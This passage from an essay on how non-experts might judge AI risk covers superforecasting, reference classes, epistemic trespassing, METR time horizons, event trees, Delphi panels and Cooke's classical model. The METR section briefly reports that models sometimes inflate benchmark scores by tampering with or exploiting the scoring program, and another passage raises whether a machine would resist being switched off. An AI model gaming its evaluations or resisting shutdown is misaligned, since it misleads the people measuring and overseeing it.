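Superforecasters did about as well in the first week of a question as untrained individuals did in the last week. Talent explains only part of this. Superforecasters could also argue with each other, and they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 of the participants, found that accurate forecasters tended to be more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics.

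### Why a group beats most of its members

Combining forecasts helped more than anything else on the list. Suppose three people forecast three events, of which the first and third happen.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event (happens) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Second event (does not) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Third event (happens) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average Brier score | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

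Somebody beats the median on every question, but it is a different person each time. Each of the three also makes one bad mistake, which the other two outvote. In a larger group, an exceptional forecaster may beat the median over many questions, but most members won't, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. Taking the median fails when people make the same mistake. If all three had given the first event a probability of 0.2, the median would also have been 0.2.

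The project's best formula gave more weight to some forecasters than others, discounted old forecasts, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, a step called extremizing. Extremizing relies on Goldman's point about independent experts. If several people arrive at 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%. Kokotajlo reports that one expert he interviewed thought the success of extremizing in the tournament was a fluke. On AI risk, where so many people have learned from the same few books and teachers, a plain median seems safer.

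### How a superforecaster would approach an AI question

A superforecaster who meets an unfamiliar question usually begins with the outside view, judging the case by the record of similar cases. Those cases form the reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. She then takes the inside view, cautiously adjusting the base rate for the particulars of the case. Finally, she compares her answer with other people's and revises it as news arrives. When the project asked whether anyone would die in a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011, its best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate for earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than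 untrained people working alone, which is why a forecaster's record has to cover many questions.

Now suppose the question is whether AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The forecaster might start from technologies that transformed the economy, such as steam power and electricity. Say she counts 20 such technologies, none of which killed so many people so quickly. The raw base rate is zero, but a forecast of zero would mean the event is impossible. A traditional fix, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of catastrophes and two to the number of cases, which gives a forecast of 1/22, or about 4.5%.

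She then considers that AI, unlike a steam engine, can pursue goals, but also that people have had more warning about AI than they had about steam. If she gives the first point more weight, she may raise her estimate to 6%. When she learns that forecasters she respects have a median of 3%, she settles on 4%. Later she reads about an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which she thinks is 1.5 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Her odds rise from 4:96 to 6:96, a probability of about 6%.

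All these adjustments matter less than the reference class she started from. The case counts below are illustrative, except in the last row, where the two cases are nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

| Reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable inventions of any kind | 200 | 0 | 1/202 = 0.5% |
| Technologies that transformed the economy | 20 | 0 | 1/22 = 4.5% |
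| Technologies that could kill on this scale | 2 | 0 | 1/4 = 25% |

None of the classes contains a catastrophe, yet the highest estimate is about 50 times the lowest. The highest comes from a class with only two cases, so it mostly reflects Laplace's rule itself, which gives 50% before any cases are counted. Kokotajlo says that superforecasters often combine several reference classes, but the result here depends on how they are combined, since the mean of the three estimates is 10% and the median is 4.5%. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls disputes in which each side insists on its own class "reference class tennis". Some critics think that no class fits AI at all.

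### The case for asking forecasters about AI risk

People who hold this view point out that nobody, including specialists in AI safety, has a record of predicting unprecedented catastrophes. They argue that the next best evidence of judgment is a record on other questions, which superforecasters have.

Their skill also seems fairly general. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed accurate two years in a row on hundreds of questions across many subjects. Kokotajlo says that people who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others. Subject knowledge seems to stop improving forecasts quite early. Gardner and Tetlock say that in politics and economics the gains level off at about the knowledge of an attentive reader of *The Economist*. Tetlock says the Good Judgment Project beat a prediction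 market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25 or 30%.

Some of the mistakes that forecasters learn to avoid are the same in every field. If an event has a probability *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

At 1% a year this comes to 63.4% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study notes that people who average the yearly risks will say 1% and people who add them up will say 100%. A virologist or a programmer could easily make either mistake about AI. Kokotajlo describes a mistake he made while answering a series of questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about the probability of extinction from different causes. He noticed that his answers were heading for a total above 100%. If he had thought about only one or two of the causes, he would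 have kept his inflated estimates for them.

### Short horizons and small probabilities

The main objection is that superforecasters earned their record on short-range questions. Questions in the project's first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) says that most of the project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead. A forecast about 2100 is for more than 70 years ahead. Tetlock himself has written that there is no evidence of anyone forecasting politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and that accuracy in his 2005 study fell towards chance as forecasts approached five years out. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller fall than he had assumed, but few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by then.

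Tetlock and colleagues later analyzed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The nuclear result weakens the case for ranking generalists above specialists on AI, because nuclear proliferation, like AI risk, involves both a dangerous technology and international politics. But the study was small, participants had little time to think, and the generalists had not been selected for their record in forecasting tournaments. It also covered only events that were neither very rare nor very common, so it provides little evidence about who would better predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

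The size of the probabilities is a separate and perhaps worse problem. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the tournament's organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. Much of the argument about AI risk is about whether the probability is nearer 0.5% or 5%, and that difference barely affects tournament scores. If events of some kind happen 5% of the time, a person who always says 0.5% will score only 0.002 Brier points worse per question, on average, than one who always says 5%, so it would take several hundred questions to tell them apart with any confidence. An excellent superforecaster could therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten about rare events.

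Forecasters can reply that specialists do no better on either count. Most of the old long-range forecasts Muehlhauser found were too vague to score or gave no probabilities, and according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI forecasting still has too few resolved predictions to show whose probabilities deserve trust. There is also some evidence that superforecasters keep their lead over longer horizons, since they were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. For questions about events decades away, Tetlock proposes scoring people on nearer, more precise questions whose answers would be evidence about the distant ones.

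The reply is a good reason to consult superforecasters, but it doesn't show that their judgement should override a specialist's. Tetlock's proposal would help most if people agreed on what the nearer events would mean, and over AI they often don't. A forecaster also needs to know something about AI to tell which reference class suits it. Scott Alexander's post *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey's account of taking part as a superforecaster in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Sceptics also pointed out that the internet had done less for economic growth than people predicted. These are reasonable reference classes for whether AI will become powerful, but they don't help much in predicting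 what a powerful AI would do. McCluskey's main success was with a participant who found it deeply mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey referred him to computer scientist Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, the participant began to think that the problem might be solvable.

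## The view that an outsider can check the argument directly

McCluskey's fellow forecaster could look at Pearl's theory and judge for himself whether it made the problem less mysterious, without first establishing that Pearl was a reliable expert. Some people think generalists should do this far more often. Much of the case for an AI catastrophe is in print and in plain English, as are the replies to it. A patient outsider can read both, look up the evidence and see whether the conclusion follows.

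### Minimal-trust investigations

In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the most demanding way to check an argument directly. Most of his beliefs rest on trust, but occasionally he sets that trust aside for one narrow claim and studies the case for and against it until he can keep up with the experts. He says this always takes enormously more work than reading both sides of a debate, and he thinks the vast majority of people have never done it.

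Karnofsky's main example is the claim that insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. The usual case for them is that a review of randomized trials found that nets saved 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected, and a net costs a few dollars. He read the whole review and many of the trials behind it. He learned that some trial staff had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used their nets, which charities don't do. The most recent trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Mosquitoes might also have become resistant to the insecticide since then.

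GiveWell therefore collected surveys of net use, read manufacturers' product descriptions, watched charities distribute nets and asked them for their records. Some people told the team that malaria fell wherever nets arrived. When the team looked for the data, it found at least one case in which the malaria figures were estimates that assumed nets reduce malaria. The original case held up fairly well. Karnofsky concluded that people probably used their nets properly 60–80% of the time, about as often as in the trials, though he still worried about insecticide resistance. He calls this result exceptional because GiveWell's investigations of other programmes usually left much more doubt.

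He still takes 99% of his beliefs on trust, including most of what he believes about climate change. The investigations help him decide what and whom to trust. He has learned to be wary of social science without experiments, for example, because people who eat a lot of vegetables also tend to do many other things that are good for them. To find people he can trust on a large subject, he studies a small part of it in depth, looks for people who reason well about that part, and then trusts them on the rest. They don't have to agree with him, but they should be thoughtful, open-minded and responsive.

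Investigating one part of AI risk is more realistic for a generalist than investigating the whole subject. She could read every study of whether chatbots help amateurs make viruses, then see which commentators describe those studies accurately. Karnofsky admits that she might misunderstand the part she chose, and that some good experts won't know its details. A bigger difficulty is that AI risk spans several fields, so a commentator who is careful about virology trials may be careless about arms control.

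Some checks take much less time. When one person criticises another for saying something, Karnofsky sometimes looks up the original, and he is surprised by how often the critic has misrepresented it. Anyone who compares the abstract of Field's survey with its results can find a similar slip. Karnofsky also thinks laypeople can assess a lot of analytic philosophy without taking a huge amount of time, because the evidence is mostly arguments and thought experiments. Instrumental convergence is partly an argument of this kind. An outsider can ask whether the theorem-proving machine would really have a reason to resist being switched off, and look for exceptions, without knowing how to train one. But she can't find out this way whether the systems companies build will have the kind of goals the argument assumes.

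### When experts are likely to be wrong

An outsider who checks an argument carefully may still disagree with most of the experts. Lewis would tell her to give her own conclusion no special weight. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) calls this sort of advice modest epistemology and thinks it is a mistake. He would tell her to ask first what rewards the experts get for being right.

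He would never bet on his own prediction that Microsoft's share price will move 5% in two months. Trading firms hire people with physics doctorates to look for errors in share prices and pay them well when they succeed. When these people trade on an error, their trades also correct it. If an outsider thinks she has spotted an easy profit that they all missed, she has probably made a mistake.

The Bank of Japan was in a very different position. Yudkowsky believed that it was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. A single committee controlled the policy, and its members earned no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who saw the error couldn't correct it, or even profit from it once share prices reflected it. So the error could persist even if many economists knew about it. Yudkowsky reached his view by reading several economists'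 blogs and siding with one of them, Scott Sumner.

In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he says that picking the right expert in an existing dispute takes far less work than making an original contribution to a healthy field, just as guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race is much easier than winning it. Levy concedes much the same point. This is probably the best argument for checking AI risk directly, because each side has already searched for the other's weak points and the outsider only has to see which objections have good answers. But someone choosing between runners can look up their past times, and no similar record exists for predictions of human extinction.

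Yudkowsky's test gives an outsider no reason to trust the median answer in the AI Impacts surveys as she would a share price, because nobody is rewarded for estimating the chance of extinction accurately or soon learns whether they were right. This makes it easier to believe that the experts are wrong, but she still can't tell whether their estimates are too high or too low. People who warn of catastrophe, people who dismiss it and the outsider herself all lack quick feedback. Yudkowsky himself warns against sloppy cynicism, which would let her find a broken institution behind every opinion she dislikes.

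Yudkowsky admits that his own judgment has a mixed record. When his girlfriend had a headache and saw blobs of colour on one side, he feared a stroke, but it was her first migraine. On the other hand, a dermatologist once gave him a steroid cream for eczema that did nothing for his dandruff. Eight years later he read online that a fungus often causes dandruff, ordered a strong antifungal shampoo from Thailand, and largely got rid of the dandruff. He concludes that he shouldn't trust his doctor on significant questions without checking, and that he shouldn't trust himself either. He also lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster than Yudkowsky expected.

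He presents the Japanese case as a success. In 2013 the bank began creating far more money, and he reports that real economic growth reached 2.3% after a period of falling output. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, looked up the government's figures and found that output had not been falling before 2013, except in the Great Recession. He could see no significant change in the trend afterwards. The bank also did not achieve its 2% inflation target for any sustained period until at least 2022.

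The new policy may still have helped, since Japan's ageing workforce was slowing growth anyway, and Barnett doesn't claim the bank was wrong to print more money. Sumner's theory is mainly about total spending before adjusting for inflation, so real output was a poor test of it. Yudkowsky may have chosen a good economist and then misread the evidence about whether that economist was right. An outsider who sides with one camp on AI risk can easily do the same, because she also has to understand what its experts are predicting. Yudkowsky's mistake was at least easy to find, since anyone can download Japan's growth figures.

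### The trespasser's defences

Linus Pauling checked the medical argument about vitamin C for himself and got it wrong. When researchers rejected his claims, he accused them of fraud and careless science. Makers of vitamin C tablets helped pay for his campaign. Pauling could follow a scientific argument, and he even had an explanation for the experts' supposed mistakes. Ballantyne uses his case to ask when, if ever, someone in Pauling's position could justifiably stay confident. He considers three defences of that confidence and thinks they will rarely work.

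The trespasser might claim that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is reasonable for astrology, but people are often too quick to dismiss research they don't do themselves. Many philosophers from distant specialities have told Ballantyne that a famous problem in his own was a waste of time. To know that a field is worthless, one usually has to learn a good deal about it or rely on somebody who has. In the AI debate, a computer scientist who calls safety research pseudoscience needs to have read it, and a safety researcher who ignores economics needs a reason to think that diminishing returns don't matter.

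An outsider might also claim that evidence from her own field settles the question. She should then wonder why well-informed people are still arguing about it. Conclusive evidence is rare on questions that span several fields, and someone who believes she has it should at least show it to those who disagree.

Ballantyne expects outsiders to argue most often that their skills carry over. A physicist might say that he knows how to think critically, and that this is all another field requires. Even if he is right, he still lacks that field's evidence. Psychologists have also found that the transfer of skills tends to fail as the new task becomes less like the old one. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at an underwater target with an air gun, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth, which was a small change. But children in Brazil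 who calculated prices correctly while selling food in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school, and people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about war.

People can also apply a skill where it doesn't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number. One boy explained that he had only needed to add. An outsider who is good with numbers could make a similar mistake about AI risk by calculating a precise probability from figures that have little to do with the question.

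Ballantyne also gives a more encouraging example, in which professional historians and school pupils read conflicting documents about the first battle of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did better than the pupils because they knew to ask who had written each document and why. Habits like these would help someone reading a company's safety report, though they wouldn't enable her to spot the omissions a virologist would notice.

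Ballantyne says we can find out whether a skill has carried over to a new field by looking for a record of good judgement there. If a classical pianist claims he can play jazz without having studied it, people should ask him to play. Trespassers seldom have such a record. They may also be unable to notice their own mistakes, since recognising a bad judgement often takes the same knowledge as making a good one.

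Ballantyne does allow the outsider a few options. She can point out that an expert has contradicted himself, as Socrates did, without knowing the expert's subject. She can make a conditional claim, such as that if machine-learning researchers are right about how fast models improve, a certain law will come into force too late. She can also ask someone from the other field to check her conclusion, which would be more reasonable if that person approved it. Ballantyne likens this help to an easement, the legal right to cross another person's land. On AI risk, she would need help from several such experts, and they might disagree.

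His argument is strongest against an outsider who reaches a confident verdict on the whole question, but it applies in the same way to a machine-learning researcher who does so. It therefore gives the outsider a reason to be less sure of her conclusion, but not a reason to adopt the researcher's.

### Who draws the boundaries

Noah Smith, who writes about economics, objects in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that Ballantyne never settles who decides where a field begins and ends. Communities of experts mostly judge their own members. This often works, but it also lets a group control an area of knowledge without having the expertise it claims. Smith calls this epistemic squatting. One of his examples is a school of economists whose models of the whole economy bore little resemblance to reality. Other economists had refuted those models for years, he says, but the school stayed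 dominant until critics took their case to the public.

Smith also thinks Ballantyne ignores the benefits of trespassing. He gives the example of the writer Zeynep Tufekci, who argued publicly early in the Covid-19 pandemic that masks were useful when health authorities said otherwise. The authorities later agreed with her. He also describes researchers asking roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make safety gear comfortable enough for people to wear. Each group had more original ideas for the other groups' gear than for its own.

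These examples are a good reason to let outsiders speak, but they are less useful to an outsider deciding whether to trust her own judgment. A new idea about kneepads is easy to try, and anyone who finds the result uncomfortable can drop it. Smith accepts that many outsiders spread harmful nonsense during the pandemic, and he offers no way to tell in advance which ones would turn out like Tufekci. His question about boundaries is harder to dismiss, because no profession obviously owns the subject of AI risk. Machine-learning researchers can accuse philosophers of trespassing when they write about it, and philosophers can reply that engineers are squatting on questions about goals and values.

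Jamie Watson, a philosopher who also advises hospitals on ethics, argues that crossing boundaries between fields is justified more often than Ballantyne allows, because people who work near a boundary learn a good deal about the neighbouring field. If a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, the blood specialist in charge may know that the patient can't absorb enough nutrition to qualify for one, and can reject the advice without claiming to be an expert on cancer. Similarly, an estate agent who has seen hundreds of mortgages may spot an error that the lender missed. Watson calls such people neighbours, and thinks their authority extends as far as the two fields overlap.

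By that standard, a machine-learning researcher can say a lot about how thieves might use a stolen model, and an official who has written rules for drug companies can say a lot about whether AI companies would obey similar ones. Neither has much authority on the parts of AI risk further from their own field. Watson recommends that laypeople consult experts from several neighbouring fields who are free to disagree. He concedes that this helps less when a problem is new and the experts are unsure, as they were about Covid-19 in early 2020, and AI risk has the same difficulty.

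### How well skilled outsiders do

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They had specialists write the questions because they wanted ones that a clever person couldn't answer just by searching the web. In tests, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could use any website, but not an AI assistant.

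Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, the outsiders knew about

(0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 12%

of the answers, and the experts about 53%. This counts against the comparison with picking the winner of a race. The outsiders only had to choose from answers that someone else had supplied, and half an hour of research barely helped them.

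The test was deliberately hard for outsiders, though, because question writers earned extra for questions that experts got right and outsiders got wrong. No one argued for the different options, either. In a public dispute, an outsider can read each expert's reasons, see how other experts respond, and spend weeks on a point that matters. The result is most relevant to narrow technical claims, such as whether a particular change to a virus would make it spread more easily. A generalist who has spent an evening researching such a claim online probably knows much less about it than she thinks.

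Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied that kind of overconfidence in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The ratings fell after participants wrote out, step by step, how one of these things worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for explanations of how things work than for facts, procedures or film plots, perhaps because people can easily tell whether they remember a plot.

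Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found that people who tried to explain exactly how a political policy would produce its effects became less sure that they understood it and took more moderate positions. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the experiment three times, people again lowered their ratings of their own understanding, but they didn't become more moderate. So the exercise may not change anyone's mind, but it is a quick way to find gaps in understanding. An outsider who believes that a stolen model could lead to an epidemic, or that engineers could always switch off a dangerous system, can write down every step in between. Most people will get stuck quite early, and the step where they get stuck is a good one to ask a specialist about.

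### An example: how long until AI can do a month's work?

A forecast often used in arguments about AI risk shows how much of an argument an outsider can check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon." It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model try the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

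In January 2026 METR gave a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic had released in November 2025. People who expect rapid progress extend the trend and ask when the horizon will reach a working month, or about 167 hours. The number of doublings this requires is

log₂(167 × 60 / 320) = log₂(31.3) ≈ 5.

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes, and METR's January figures include three doubling times, each for a trend with a different starting point.

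| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 15 months | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 21 months | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 32 months | July 2028 |

An outsider can check all of this with a calculator. She will find that the choice of starting year moves the date by about 17 months, even with the same data. She can also ask what each choice assumes. Starting in 2024 makes sense if progress really sped up then, but it leaves fewer models to fit, so one or two unusual ones have more influence. Starting in 2019 uses more data but gives too late a date if the faster pace continues.

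She can test the effect of measurement error too. METR publishes an error range with each horizon, and the ranges are wide for the strongest models. If Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon were half of what METR reported, the trend would need one more doubling, which would delay the date by three to six and a half months. An error of that size matters less than the choice of starting year. The definition of a horizon should also make her cautious, since a model with a one-month horizon would still fail half of all month-long tasks.

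Other questions about the forecast need expertise, such as whether METR's tasks resemble real work. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score most of them, whereas real projects often involve vague requests, colleagues and undocumented old code. Someone new to a piece of software may also take far longer to fix it than the person who maintains it, so the horizon depends on whom METR timed. A layperson can see these differences, but judging how much they matter takes experience in software.

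Cheating is even harder for her to judge. Models sometimes get a high score by tampering with the program that scores their work or exploiting a flaw in it. The time horizon is longer if METR counts these attempts as successes than if it counts them as failures. Somebody who understands the code has to read what the model did and decide whether it found a clever solution or cheated.

An outsider would also need to know that METR has revised its figures since January. In March 2026 it corrected a problem in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full amount, to 256 minutes, each date in the table would be one to two months later, and perhaps more, because lower values for recent models would also flatten the trend. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a horizon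 of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A working month is almost three and a half doublings beyond that limit, so METR would need longer tasks before anyone could check whether the trend had continued that far.

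## The view that the question should be divided among specialists

Some people would split the whole judgement about AI risk into questions small enough for one field, put each question to people who know that field, and combine the answers by a procedure fixed in advance. Analysts call the splitting decomposition. For example, an outsider can do the arithmetic to extend METR's trend herself, but she needs a software engineer to tell her whether METR's tasks resemble real work.

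If no one can be an expert in every field that AI risk involves, dividing the question among specialists looks like the obvious solution. A virologist would estimate only how often an amateur with written instructions would manage to grow a particular virus, not the probability of global catastrophe. Experts also become easier to choose, because it is much simpler to find out who knows about growing viruses than who knows about AI risk.

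Decomposition also shows where people disagree. Two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 25% may not know why they differ. If both estimate the same six component probabilities, they may find that they agree on five and differ only on how likely governments are to step in. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give this as a reason for publishing numbers that they admit are very uncertain. Experts can point to the exact number they reject, which they can't do with a general statement that the risk is serious.

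### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear power. By the early 1970s no commercial reactor had released enough radiation to kill large numbers of people, so nobody could calculate a rate from past disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission addressed this problem in the Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe the study in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and say they take inspiration from it for modeling AI risk.

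An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and works forwards. It branches at each safety system, such as the emergency power, the water pumps or the containment building, depending on whether that system works. Each path ends in a different outcome, from a ruined reactor to a cloud of radioactive material over a city.

A fault tree works backwards from one failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The pumps might deliver no water if the main supply and the backup generator both fail, or if an operator has left a valve shut. The analyst combines the probabilities of the causes according to whether "and" or "or" links them, then uses the result in the event tree as the probability of one branch.

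The trees let people from many fields work on the same question. Materials engineers could judge the pipes, electrical engineers the generators, and psychologists the operators' mistakes. Meteorologists could work out where a radioactive cloud would go, and doctors what it would do to people. The study's director, the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, didn't need to be an expert in all these fields. The team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

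The Commission then asked a group of outside scientists, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the work. They reported in 1978 that the method was sound and deserved wider use. But they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought it had greatly understated its own uncertainty. There was little data on some failures, and a single cause, such as a fire, could disable several safety systems that the study treated as separate. The reviewers also said the study's summary, the part most people read, was misleading. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

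Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had ranked small leaks and human error among the most important sources of risk, although regulators had worried more about large pipe breaks. One accident can't prove that the ranking was right, but it suggests that people can use a tree to find the right weak spots even when they shouldn't trust its total.

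The method will probably work less well for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that it assumes engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. Engineers can do this fairly well for a reactor, which has known parts and one function, but they have no such list for an AI system that answers questions from millions of people.

### Delphi: anonymous rounds with feedback

A tree also needs a number for every branch, and for many branches in AI risk there are no data. Someone has to ask experts, which is called expert elicitation when it follows a set procedure. The best-known procedure is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. A typical study has these steps:

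1. The organisers choose a panel and write the questions.
2. Each expert answers privately, giving a number and the reasons for it.
3. The organisers send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
4. Each expert answers again, and may change the number or keep it.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop moving, and then combine them.

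Suppose four virologists think an amateur has a 2% chance of completing some laboratory step, and a fifth says 30% because she knows that companies now sell a kit for it. In an ordinary meeting, she might say nothing if she were the most junior person there. In a Delphi study, the others read about the kit without knowing who mentioned it, and can raise their estimates without embarrassment. If the fifth virologist had instead misread the question, she would probably notice when she saw the other answers.

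However, agreement in the last round doesn't show that the panel has learned anything. People may move towards the middle because they dislike standing out, even anonymously. If the four ignore the kit and the fifth gives way, the panel will look more certain but will have discarded its best evidence. Readers should therefore look at the reasons for the changes as well as the final numbers.

### Cooke's classical model: weights earned on test questions

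The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a procedure, now known as the classical model, that unlike Delphi tests whether the experts are good at estimating. Before answering the questions that matter, the experts answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't.

For each test question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that she thinks it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the truth should fall in the four intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times over 20 questions.

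Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. Let *N* be the number of test questions, *p*ₖ the probability the expert gave to interval *k*, and *s*ₖ the share of questions on which the truth fell there. The mismatch between them is

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ / *p*ₖ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least this large. Analysts calculate it from a chi-squared distribution, here with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is excellent, and a score near 0 means that chance poorly explains the mismatch.

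An expert could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores information. The organisers take a range that covers everyone's answers and the truth, with 10% added at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of that range that interval *k* takes up, the information score on one question is

Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *r*ₖ),

and the organisers average this over the questions. Narrower ranges score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores.

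In an invented example with 20 test questions, Eli's 90% ranges span about 8% of the plausible range, Dana's about 19% and Fay's about 38%.

| Expert | Truths in each interval (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1, 10, 7, 2 | 0.71 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 85% |
| Eli | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0.012 | 1% |
| Fay | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 14% |

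Eli sounds the most precise, but 8 of the 20 truths fell outside his 90% ranges, when only 2 should have. His mismatch is

2 × 20 × (2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)) = 12.4,

which gives a calibration score of 0.006. Fay's ranges were so wide that they caught every answer, and she loses weight for telling people little.

Now suppose the organisers ask how AI will affect ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Dana's answers imply a 10% chance that successful attacks will at least double, Eli's imply 60% and Fay's imply 30%. The plain average is 33%, but the weighted average is 13% because Eli's forecast gets very little weight. The full model can also drop experts whose calibration scores fall below a minimum. The organisers set that minimum at the level that gives the combined forecast the best result on the test questions.

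### Does weighting beat a plain average?

There is good reason to test experts, since Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate. The scores also seem to reflect real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an experiment where teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than its students on both calibration and information when the questions were technical.

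It is less clear that the weights improve the combined forecast. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 applications. But they compared the two on the same test questions that had set the weights, and they measured success by Cooke's own score, the product of calibration and information. Both choices tend to favor performance weights, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects to earlier comparisons for both reasons.

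Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 applications. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that one-sided would happen about one time in a thousand. Earlier researchers who left out one question at a time had found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen found that they did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they extended the comparison to 40. Cooke replies that leaving out one question is unfair to his method, because it gives extra weight to the experts who did badly on the question they then have to predict.

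On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts were less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones, scoring about 75% as high. They got their 26 wins because their ranges were much narrower, with about twice the information. An engineer choosing between two designs may gladly accept that trade-off. But overconfidence is one of the main worries in judging AI risk, so a plain average with wider ranges may be the better choice there. As *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) mentions, a plain average also avoids having to decide whether the weights are right.

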